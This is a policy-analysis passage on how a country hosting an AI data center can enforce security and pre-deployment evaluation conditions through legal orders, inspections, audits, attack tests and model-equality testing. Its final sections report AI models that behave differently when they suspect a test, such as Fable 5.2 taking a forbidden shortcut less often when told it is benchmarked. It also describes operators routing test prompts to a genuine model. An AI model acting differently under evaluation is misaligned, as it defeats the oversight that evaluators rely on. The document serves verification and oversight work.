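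China's Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. In April 2024, the European Commission raided the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' mailboxes stored in China. Nuctech cited Chinese law in objecting to the demand, but the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend it in August 2024. The decision was provisional, but it suggests that a local subsidiary cannot avoid an order just because the data is stored abroad.

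Export controls can also restrict what an inspector sees. Under US rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export, even if no document leaves the room. An operator might cite these rules to withhold chip designs or detailed technical manuals. In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that would have required licenses for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes that rule as rescinded, but the United States could issue a similar one. Serial numbers, power readings and training dates are much less likely to be controlled.

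Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse. Under the EU's implementing regulation, developers cannot withhold information on the grounds that it is secret. The Commission must protect the material it receives, and its outside experts must commit to confidentiality and keep adequate security. A host without such safeguards will face more credible objections. Communications with lawyers are harder to obtain than trade secrets, so an operator has an incentive to let its law firm lead any internal investigation.

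### Investment claims and diplomatic pressure

A foreign investor may also claim compensation under an investment treaty. In 2009, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall sought about €1.4 billion from Germany over environmental conditions in Hamburg's water permit for a coal power plant. The settlement loosened those conditions. A tribunal usually awards money rather than cancelling the order, but the threat of a large claim can be enough to change a regulator's mind.

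The risk of an investor claim depends on the treaty and the timing. The free trade agreement between the United States and Australia does not let investors sue the state before an international tribunal, but an American company could try to invest through a third country whose treaty with Australia does. Philip Morris tried this against Australia's tobacco packaging law, through a subsidiary in Hong Kong, and lost in 2015 because it had restructured when the dispute was already foreseeable. Conditions the operator accepted before building are harder to challenge than conditions added later. The host should avoid promising in an investment agreement that future safety laws will not apply to the site.

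The home state can apply pressure without any legal claim. After the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. For a host that depends on American chips, a threat to delay export licenses could be more serious.

### Foreign law inside the building

Some states allow parts of a data center on their territory to operate under another country's law. In a "data embassy", a foreign government stores its data on servers that the host has agreed not to search or seize. Estonia set one up in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty. This arrangement was meant for government records, such as the land register, and has little effect on AI safety conditions.

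Saudi Arabia has proposed extending data embassies to companies. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025, which would create three types of hub. The first would be reserved for a foreign government's own use. In the second, a company would operate the data center under a foreign state's law, with that state's agreement. In the third, a provider's data center would stay under Saudi law, but foreign law would govern its customers' data. A&O Shearman lists Saudi Arabia among the countries that have set themselves up to host data embassies, but it is unclear whether the draft has become law.

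If the example site were a hub of the second type, the host might lose the right to enter the halls or demand logs. It would still have the satellite images and the grid meter. A host that wants to offer such hubs should therefore exclude its safety conditions from the immunity before signing.

Private contracts and export licenses can have a similar effect. Microsoft runs its cloud systems inside data centers owned by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, under an unpublished agreement that sends disputes to arbitration in London. Chavez also reports that US licenses for chips bound for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia were expected to require logging and give the United States inspection rights. The home state could then know more about the site than the host does, unless the permit entitles the host to copies, as it could for export reports.

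### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into customers' encrypted iCloud data. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids the recipient to reveal that the notice exists. The Washington Post reported it in February. Britain wanted access to the data of users worldwide, but under Apple's strongest protection, Advanced Data Protection, only the users hold the keys, so Apple could not hand over readable data without changing its product.

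Apple was subject to British jurisdiction and the law was clear, but Britain did not get what it had ordered. Later in February, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in April that the basic facts of the case could not stay secret.

The American government also objected. Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said access to Americans' data would be an egregious violation of their privacy, and asked lawyers whether the order broke the two countries' CLOUD Act agreement. On August 18, she announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, limited to British users' data.

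Britain wanted Apple to weaken a product's security, which would have affected customers in many countries. A request for one data center's training records affects fewer people and gives the home state less reason to object. Still, Britain met resistance even though it is a close ally of the United States and already had a data agreement with it, and its reported new order covers only British users. A host with less influence should expect similar resistance if it demands records about a developer's models everywhere, so it should begin with records of what happened on its own territory.

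The case is also a reason to publish the conditions. Britain's order stayed secret for about a month, and then the secrecy itself was disputed. A public permit condition lets the operator decide before construction whether it can comply, and makes it hard for the operator to claim later that the duty was a surprise.

### What a compelled answer is worth

The main objection to legal compulsion is that a compelled answer still depends on the operator's staff, who choose which records to search. Penalties, seizures and comparisons with other records can reduce this dependence but not remove it.

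A penalty for false statements makes lying less attractive if the host has some chance of discovering the lie. Lying pays when

Gain from lying > chance of discovery × penalty

Suppose a truthful answer would lead to a month's suspension that costs the operator $100 million, and the host discovers one lie in ten. To deter lying, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. A fine of 3% of turnover would reach that amount only for companies with turnover above about $33 billion a year. For smaller companies, the host would need to threaten to revoke the permit or get better at discovering lies. If it discovered half of them, a penalty of just over $200 million would be enough.

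The host can also make individuals responsible. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator can require a company to name a senior manager, who may commit an offense by failing to prevent the company from giving false answers. For a data center, that person should live in the host state, since the home state is unlikely to extradite anyone over a siting condition. But a local manager has not lied if they pass on a false figure from headquarters that they believe is true.

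Seizing documents gives investigators emails, work orders and invoices from before the investigation, when employees had no reason to mislead a regulator. An operator can invent a training log after it receives an order, but it is harder to make it match months of messages that investigators have already copied.

Even an unannounced search depends partly on cooperation. Commission officials inspected premises in Ireland linked to the online marketplace Temu from December 2 to 5, 2025, in an investigation of foreign subsidies. In July 2026, the law firm Sorainen (2026) reported the Commission's preliminary view that Temu had failed to supply information about its IT systems and certain business records, which the inspectors had not obtained during the search. Investigators who seize disks from a data center may be unable to read them, because the operator can encrypt the data and keep the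 keys abroad.

Comparing records is most useful when they come from people with different interests. If the operator of the example site says that a tenant used 5,000 processors for ten days, the host can ask the tenant for its invoices and the tax office for the operator's declared income. It can then compare both with the grid meter readings and the inspectors' chip count. A false answer would have to match all four records, and understating the invoices could expose the operator to a charge of tax fraud. The host should question the operator and the tenant at the same time, so they have less chance to agree on a story.

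These comparisons work best for facts that involve money, power or equipment, and less well for a decision made inside one company. An order can obtain only records that exist, so the host can compel a developer to hand over safety test results only if the developer ran the test.

Comparisons also help little with the parts of a training run that took place abroad, because the host cannot order companies or governments there to provide their records.

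## Checking security standards

The third condition would require the example site to protect model weights, and the systems around them, to a stated level of security. An operator breaks this condition by skipping something, such as a software update or a check on who holds an encryption key, and most such omissions are invisible from outside. The host has to decide what the stated level means before it checks anything.

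### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of AI security commonly use five levels proposed by the American research organization RAND (2024) in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each level describes the security needed to stop one of these classes and includes all the controls of the levels below it.

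| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added controls | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Not set |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data center, visitor log, encrypted weights | Not set |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, frequent sweeps for intruders, insider threat program | 2 |
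| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on data output, ban on devices near the servers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Later work has built on RAND's five levels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and they want developers to be able to meet them by 2028 or 2029. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) added five parallel levels in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* for protecting research methods, which can leak in a brief conversation. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, estimates that most leading developers are around SL2 to SL3, but the companies do not publish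 their levels.

A host should not simply write "SL3" into a permit, because the level is defined by the attackers a site can withstand, and an inspector cannot observe that. RAND lists controls for each level, but cautions that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

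No established standard for AI data centers fills this gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that developers and operators either treat their sites like ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft analysis of threats and security gaps. The agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop that month included a RAND talk titled "SL3 standard". For now, the host would have to specify the controls it wants, and could start from RAND's lists for SL2 and SL3.

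### What an inspector can and cannot see

| Control | What the host needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards, cages, visitor logs | Right of entry | Whether they work on the day of the visit |
| Shielding, hardware limits on data output | Right of entry and test equipment | Whether they meet a measured value |
| Patching of systems connected to the internet | Legal authority to scan them | Whether they have known weaknesses visible from outside |
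| Internal patching, access rights, encryption keys | Access to the operator's systems | The settings of the machines checked |
| Staff loyalty | Background checks, partly in the home state | Known warning signs |
| Copies of the weights elsewhere | Help from the developer or other states | Nothing from the site itself |

Physical controls are the easiest to inspect. An inspector can walk the fence, try the doors and check that the cages reach the ceiling. A visitor log is easy to falsify, but the host knows when its own inspectors and the grid company's engineers were there, so it can check whether their names appear. It can also send someone to try to get in without a pass, if the law or the permit allows it.

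Some controls that protect data are physical too. RAND's SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the servers holding the weights. Copying a one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but 93 days at one megabit per second. An inspector can trace the cables to confirm that no other connection exists, then measure the speed. A site that serves many users needs much more bandwidth, so a strict limit is more practical for training. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are effective and how much they would disrupt legitimate use.

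The host can check whether the operator has installed security updates on its internet-facing systems by scanning them. RAND cites automated scans that found known vulnerabilities or other security problems on about 40% of websites. To check machines behind the firewall, the inspector needs a list of them and their software versions, and has to verify the versions on a random sample.

Sampling works less well here than for a chip count, because one unpatched server may be enough for an attacker. If the example site had 11,500 servers and only one was unpatched, an inspector who checked 59 at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding it. An automated check of every machine would be better, but it would rely on the operator's software to report the results. Even a fully patched site is exposed to "zero-days", weaknesses that the software's maker does not yet know about.

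A demonstration of access controls is more convincing than a written policy. The inspector could ask an employee to export a harmless test file from the protected servers and see whether the system demands a second person's approval. The inspector could also compare the list of accounts with the payroll to find former employees who still have access. Encryption keys are harder to check because an operator can show that it keeps its keys in a tamper-resistant device, but not that nobody copied a key before it went in.

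Attackers can also get in through the building's control systems. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns that foreign adversaries may place malware in cooling systems and building-management software. At the example site, the local firm that owns the building may run some of these systems, in which case the host could inspect them without involving the operator.

### Weaknesses away from the site

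A theft may start somewhere the inspector never visits. RAND describes how the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a weakness in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the weakness more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was out of date. An inspection of the company's data centers would not have found the outdated software.

An inspector also cannot verify staff loyalty. The host's police could check the backgrounds of technicians who live in the country, but the people with the most access to the weights may work at the developer's headquarters. Background checks also find past convictions and debts more easily than a recent bribe. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government help.

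The developer may also keep copies of the same weights in several countries. RAND points out that a less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. The host should therefore word the condition to cover the copy at its own site, and should not assume that the model is safe from theft because that copy passes inspection.

### When security rules restrict the inspector

A strict security standard can make the host's other inspections harder. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest internal clearance needs a constant escort in the protected area, and staff must log everything the visitor does. An operator could delay an unannounced inspection by having no escort available. RAND's SL4 controls prohibit devices near the servers holding the weights, which could rule out the electrical current probes a host might use to detect training. The host should list its inspectors and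 sensors as exceptions in the permit and require the operator to have escorts on duty.

The operator may also regard the host as a threat. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists a host government's legal power to demand data or alter operations among the risks of building abroad. RAND says weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services conduct operations against organizations within their borders. An operator that refuses to let officials connect equipment to its network may therefore have a good security reason.

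The host can check how well the operator protects the weights without obtaining them, which reduces this conflict. Inspectors can watch an employee display the settings, without copying anything or touching the keyboard. Both sides could also agree on an outside inspector before construction. The SL5 draft makes the operator's security chief or site security manager responsible for accrediting the facility, so a host that adopted the draft unchanged would be relying on the operator to approve its own facility.

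### Powers that regulators already have

The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, covers medium-sized and large companies that provide data center services. It does not apply to data centers that a company runs only for itself. National authorities can inspect large providers on site, carry out random checks, order security audits, scan systems for weaknesses and demand evidence that the company follows its security policies. They can also impose fines, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

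However, the host state may not hold these powers. NIS2 places a data center provider under the member state where it has its main EU establishment, which is normally where it makes its cybersecurity decisions. If the example site were in Spain and the operator made those decisions in Dublin, Ireland would supervise the operator. Spanish officials could inspect the site at Ireland's request, or ask Ireland to act. A right of entry in the permit would probably give Spain more direct access.

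Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give similar powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on November 24 and the Lords were due to return to it on December 7, so it was not yet law in early December. The data center rules will also need secondary legislation before they take effect.

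The UK government's *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, says the rules would cover sites with an IT load of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if the owner uses the site only for its own needs. The example site would far exceed both thresholds. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) lists a proposal in the Lords by Baroness Kidron to let Ofcom also cover smaller sites where an incident could seriously affect the economy or daily life.

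Ofcom could demand information, interview staff, enter premises and examine the infrastructure. It could also order interim security measures and impose daily fines while a breach continued. But the UK government defines a data center service as providing the building, power, cooling and security systems, so the operator's duties may not cover the model weights a tenant stores there.

Under a law Singapore passed in October 2026, about two thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need a license, and the regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore, as Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*. Licensing gives the host state regular contact with the operator and a license it can withdraw.

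These laws mainly protect the services that depend on a data center. An operator could protect model weights poorly and still satisfy a regulator that its site will stay online. A host that wants to use existing inspectors to check for weight theft should give them that task explicitly and hire people who know how AI systems store and move weights.

### Attack tests in finance

The host could have a team try to break in instead of checking each control. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires selected banks and other financial firms to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years.

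A small control team within the firm prepares the test, and the authority approves its scope. An outside company studies who might attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers for at least 12 weeks without telling the firm's ordinary security staff. Afterwards, the testers and the security staff replay the attack together, and the firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the weaknesses.

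This kind of test takes a lot of cooperation. The firm hires and pays the testers, its control team can suspend the test, and the testers may ask that team for help if they get stuck. A host could keep more control by choosing the testers itself and placing one of its officials on the control team. It would still need the operator's agreement, preferably in the permit, because an unannounced attack on live systems could interrupt service for customers. The tenant would also have to agree if the testers might reach its systems.

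At the example site, the testers could try to copy a dummy file of the same size as the model, stored under the same protection. This would test the route a thief would take without the testers handling the real weights. RAND's SL4 controls already include attempts by the company to steal its own weights.

### What a certificate is worth

An operator that does not want government inspectors may offer a certificate from a private auditor. Two common kinds are certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 reports, which accounting firms issue. The auditor reads policies, interviews staff and tests a sample of controls, all within a scope that the operator has largely defined. An ISO certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. A certificate for the operator's headquarters may not cover the site, so the host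 should check the scope first.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often.

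The company being audited usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Under that system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. A host could copy this by choosing the auditor itself and paying it from a fee charged to the operator.

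Auditors can also certify a company that has serious weaknesses. DigiNotar, a Dutch company with an American parent, issued digital credentials that let browsers recognize genuine websites. It had passed audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers under a European standard. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to create more than 500 false credentials, including one for Google that someone used to spy on Gmail users in Iran.

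The security firm Fox-IT found that DigiNotar kept its most important servers in a room shielded against electronic eavesdropping. But the intruder could reach them over the company's network, their shared administrator password was weak, and they had no antivirus software. The public web servers ran outdated software. An inspector who checked only the room would have missed these weaknesses.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. The public learned of it at the end of August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. The Dutch government then took over management of the company's systems, and DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks.

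### Why a clean record proves little

A successful break-in proves that a site had a weakness, whether the intruder was a criminal or a hired tester. The security startup Cathedral, for example, exposed a weakness at Anthropic in 2026 when its AI agents entered the company's business systems. A site with no known break-ins may be secure, or it may have been lucky, or its operator may have missed a break-in. SecurityWeek points out that a thief can copy weights without altering the original file, so the operator may not notice the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

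A simple calculation shows how little a clean record adds. Suppose the host initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the example site is secure enough to stop a certain class of attacker. If it is not, assume a 20% chance each year that someone steals the weights, and a 10% chance that the host learns of the theft. An insecure site then has a 98% chance of getting through a year without a known breach. After five such years, the host's confidence should have risen only from 50% to about 53%:

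P(secure | no known breach) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.53

An attack test is usually more informative than waiting because the host knows that someone competent tried to get in and learns the result. As a hypothetical example, if the testers would find a way into an insecure site 70% of the time, one failed attempt should raise the host's confidence that the site is secure from 50% to 77%.

A failed attempt is evidence only about attackers who are about as capable as the testers. Thiergart and colleagues compare the attackers that SL5 should stop to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A small team working for 12 weeks could show that the example site falls short of SL5, but not that the site meets it.

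## Checking evaluation before deployment

Under the fourth condition, no model may serve users from the example site until a competent body has tested it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Tested and untested models are both files on the same servers, so replacing one with the other would not show up in satellite images, power readings or a walk-through inspection. The host therefore has to rely on records and on the model's answers.

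### Five claims in one condition

Suppose the tenant at the example site releases a new model, and the operator reports that it passed its evaluation. That report contains five claims, and the evidence for each is in a different place.

| Claim | Who holds the evidence | Best route for the host |
|---|---|---|
| A test took place | The evaluator, or the developer if it tested its own model | Ask the outside evaluator, or order the developer to produce its records |
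| It took place before release | The evaluator has the test date; a public release has a public date | External signals for a public release, legal compulsion for a private one |
| It was done on the model in question | The developer | Legal compulsion, with little to compare the answer against |
| The result was as reported | The evaluator | Get the report directly from the evaluator, or repeat the test |
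| The model now running is the one tested | The operator and the developer | Compare the model's answers with those recorded during the test |

If an outside body tested the model, the host can ask that body for the date and results without going through the operator. If the developer tested its own model, the host needs a legal order to get them. A serious evaluation produces thousands of logged answers, so a developer that cannot show any probably did not run one.

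The release date can be hard to determine because a developer may use a model internally for months, then offer it to a few customers, and only later sell it to everyone. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic announced its Mythos 5.1 model as available only to a set of American organizations. The host should define release in the permit, for example as the first time anyone outside the developer's test team uses the model at the site.

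The third claim is the hardest to check. A developer could give the evaluator a weaker model than the one it plans to release, and an evaluator that sees only answers cannot tell which model produced them. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of Scher and Thiergart's paper on verification, suggests running the evaluation on secure hardware that can confirm the model is the same one as in deployment, but existing chips may not be secure enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the work of verifying any rule on AI models is identifying which models, data and code a company used. Many of the technical methods it reviews do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner, and they could reveal a swap because the engineers who prepared the model for testing would know about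 it.

### Testing as an ordinary customer

The host can test a model sold to the public without anyone's permission. Its officials can open an account, send the model test questions and score the answers.

The formula for sampling racks also applies here. If the model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, 299 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one such answer. If none does, the host can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for questions of that kind. But someone who wants to misuse the model will keep rephrasing the question until the model helps, so the host's testers need to do the same.

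A developer may close an account that is repeatedly used to ask about weapons. The permit could protect official testers from this, but if the host tells the developer which accounts are official, the developer can treat them differently. It is safer to use several ordinary accounts and identify them as official only if the developer closes them.

A host state that tests a model as a customer cannot tell whether anyone evaluated it before release. By the time the host finds a dangerous capability, the public may have had access to it for weeks. Harm can also occur before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing the models.

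Customers also get the model with its safeguards on, such as filters that block help with cyberattacks. When the model refuses a request, a customer cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. Evaluators often need a version without safeguards, which shows what a thief could do with stolen weights. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models.

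If the tenant ran its strongest model at the example site only for its own research, the model would have no customers and the host's test accounts would never reach it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient controls on internal use before release among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The tenant could also argue that its employees are not "users", so the permit should define them as users.

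### Testing whether a service runs the declared model

An operator can save money by replacing the evaluated model with a smaller one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, but serves one about a sixth of the size. The provider could also cut costs by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with less numerical precision.

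Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that can detect such changes from the answers alone. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The test therefore compares two sets of answers, one from a reference copy of the model and one from the service. If P is the distribution of the reference answers and Q that of the service's answers, the null hypothesis is

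H₀: P = Q

To measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, the researchers counted the positions at which both have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. They then calculated a distance between the two sets:

Distance = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

If the service runs the reference model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, and the distance is close to zero. To measure how much distance arises by chance, the researchers drew both sets of answers from the reference model 1,000 times. They rejected the null hypothesis only if the service's distance was in the top 5% of the resulting distances, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

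The test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 queries in total. In the typical case, it detected a quantized or watermarked model 77.4% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden pattern in the text that identifies its source.) It also detected every replacement by a different model, except within the Llama family, where it caught about three quarters of swaps between close relatives. That last figure is the more realistic one for a host, because an operator that wanted to cheat would probably choose a close relative of the tested model.

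In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's originals. Testing each service cost less than $1. Some services differed more from the original than a different model would have. The size of the difference alone therefore does not show why a service differs or whether it is less safe.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, weekly tests of an honest service would have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. If the state repeated the test after each alarm and acted only when the second run also failed, the yearly risk of acting on a false alarm would be about 12%, assuming the runs are independent. If a single run catches a swap 77% of the time, this two-run rule would have a 60% chance of catching it in any one week and a 97% chance within four weeks.

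These tests need a reference, but for most commercial models the host has no copy of the weights. The evaluator could instead record a few hundred answers during the official test and give them to the host. It would have to use the same safeguards and settings that customers get, or the comparison could raise a false alarm.

### Detecting later changes and deliberate evasion

Some newer tests check whether a service has changed since an earlier visit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the probabilities that some services report for each possible next token. (An API is the connection through which a customer's software uses the model.) The method needs only one token per query, so hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. It was also better at distinguishing changed models from unchanged ones, giving the changed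 model the higher score 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the older test and 50% for guessing.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the method to monitor 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It counted a change only when the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and still found that undisclosed changes were widespread. A host state would therefore get many alarms from routine maintenance. It could require the operator to announce every change in advance and specify which ones need a new evaluation. An unannounced change would then be a breach in itself.

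An operator could defeat this method by no longer reporting the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers a user without special access. Its null hypothesis is that the model's parameters are the same on the user's second visit as on the first (θ₀ = θ₁). The test would not detect a swap made before the first visit, so that visit has to take place during the official evaluation.

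A dishonest operator could also try to recognize the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could spot unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. The host should therefore use prompts that look like ordinary requests.

The operator could also mix answers from the two models. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses 200 queries to test for a substitute model that gives 10% of a service's answers. On 26 real services running the open models Qwen and Gemma, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers would come from the substitute, but at 1% only about two would, which is very little evidence. If the operator served the untested model only to selected customers, the host's accounts would receive none of its answers.

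These tests expose false claims more easily than they confirm true ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to companies that resell access to well-known models. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from those of the official models. Passing would not have proved a reseller honest, because the test covers only the questions the researchers asked.

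### How governments get early access

To evaluate a model before release, a government needs the developer's consent or a law that compels access. Britain has relied on consent. AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and would need legislation to get it.

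This arrangement broke down temporarily in September 2026. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, the second time in a month it had withheld a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan quotes an American official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

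The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 report in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. It was short, but American organizations could use Mythos 5.1 while the British evaluators were still waiting.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the US government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier that year, the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan. A similar order could keep a host state's own evaluators from testing an American model.

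The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a legal right to model access as another gap in Britain's framework. But it adds that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. The EU's evaluation powers are the main exception to voluntary access, though lawyers dispute whether those powers apply before release.

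A state that hosts a data center can also require its evaluator's approval before a model runs there, which gives the developer a reason to provide access. This gives the host more influence than AISI has, but the operator might be unable to comply with both states if the home state forbids sharing the model before deployment. In that case, the host could accept an evaluation by the home state's agency, but it would then depend on that government to report the result accurately.

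### When the model recognizes the test

An evaluator with early access still has to consider whether the model behaves normally during the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of this weakening was happening faster than expected. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 also reports this figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

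This figure does not show how often the model's suspicion changed its behavior, or whether the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. If the model also suspected a test in 90% of real conversations, its suspicion would be a poor guide to whether it was being tested.

An experiment on a related public model suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). The result is tentative, since peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment and measured a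 single task because of the cost. Still, a host that saw only the 7% figure would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 takes the shortcut by about fivefold.

Anthropic looked for similar effects inside Mythos 5.2, using tools that examine a model's internal workings. It found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little indication of how the model's behavior changed. A host that tests the model as a customer cannot do this kind of analysis, because it has no access to the model's internals.

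An evaluation is more informative when it finds a dangerous capability than when it finds none. A model that gives working instructions for a dangerous task has that capability, whether or not it detected signs of a test. A refusal or failure is weaker evidence because the model may have behaved differently after detecting such signs.

The host could run each test twice, once with a sentence telling the model that it is being tested and once without, and compare the results. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the better result. A small difference would give only limited reassurance, because a model that already suspects a test may behave the same way both times. The host can reduce this problem by using realistic tasks from ordinary work, but it cannot be sure that the model hasn't recognized the test.

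### A model can cross borders and the site cannot

The siting condition applies to a building, but a developer can copy a model to many countries. A company might train a model in the United States, have it tested in Britain and serve it from the example site. Whether the condition applies depends on what the site does.

| Situation | Does the condition apply? | What the host would need instead |
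|---|---|---|
| The site serves the model to the host's residents | Yes | Nothing further |
| The site serves the model only to users abroad | Yes | Nothing further, though a law on selling models in the host state may not apply |
| The site trains a model that runs only in other countries | No | A condition on training or on moving the weights |
| The host's residents use a model that runs abroad | No | A law on selling or offering models |

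If the host bars an untested model from the site, the developer may still be able to serve the host's residents from a neighboring country. A data center 1,000 kilometers away would add only about ten milliseconds to each response. The host would then lose the business without keeping the model from its residents. A siting condition therefore works best alongside a law on which models companies may offer in the country.

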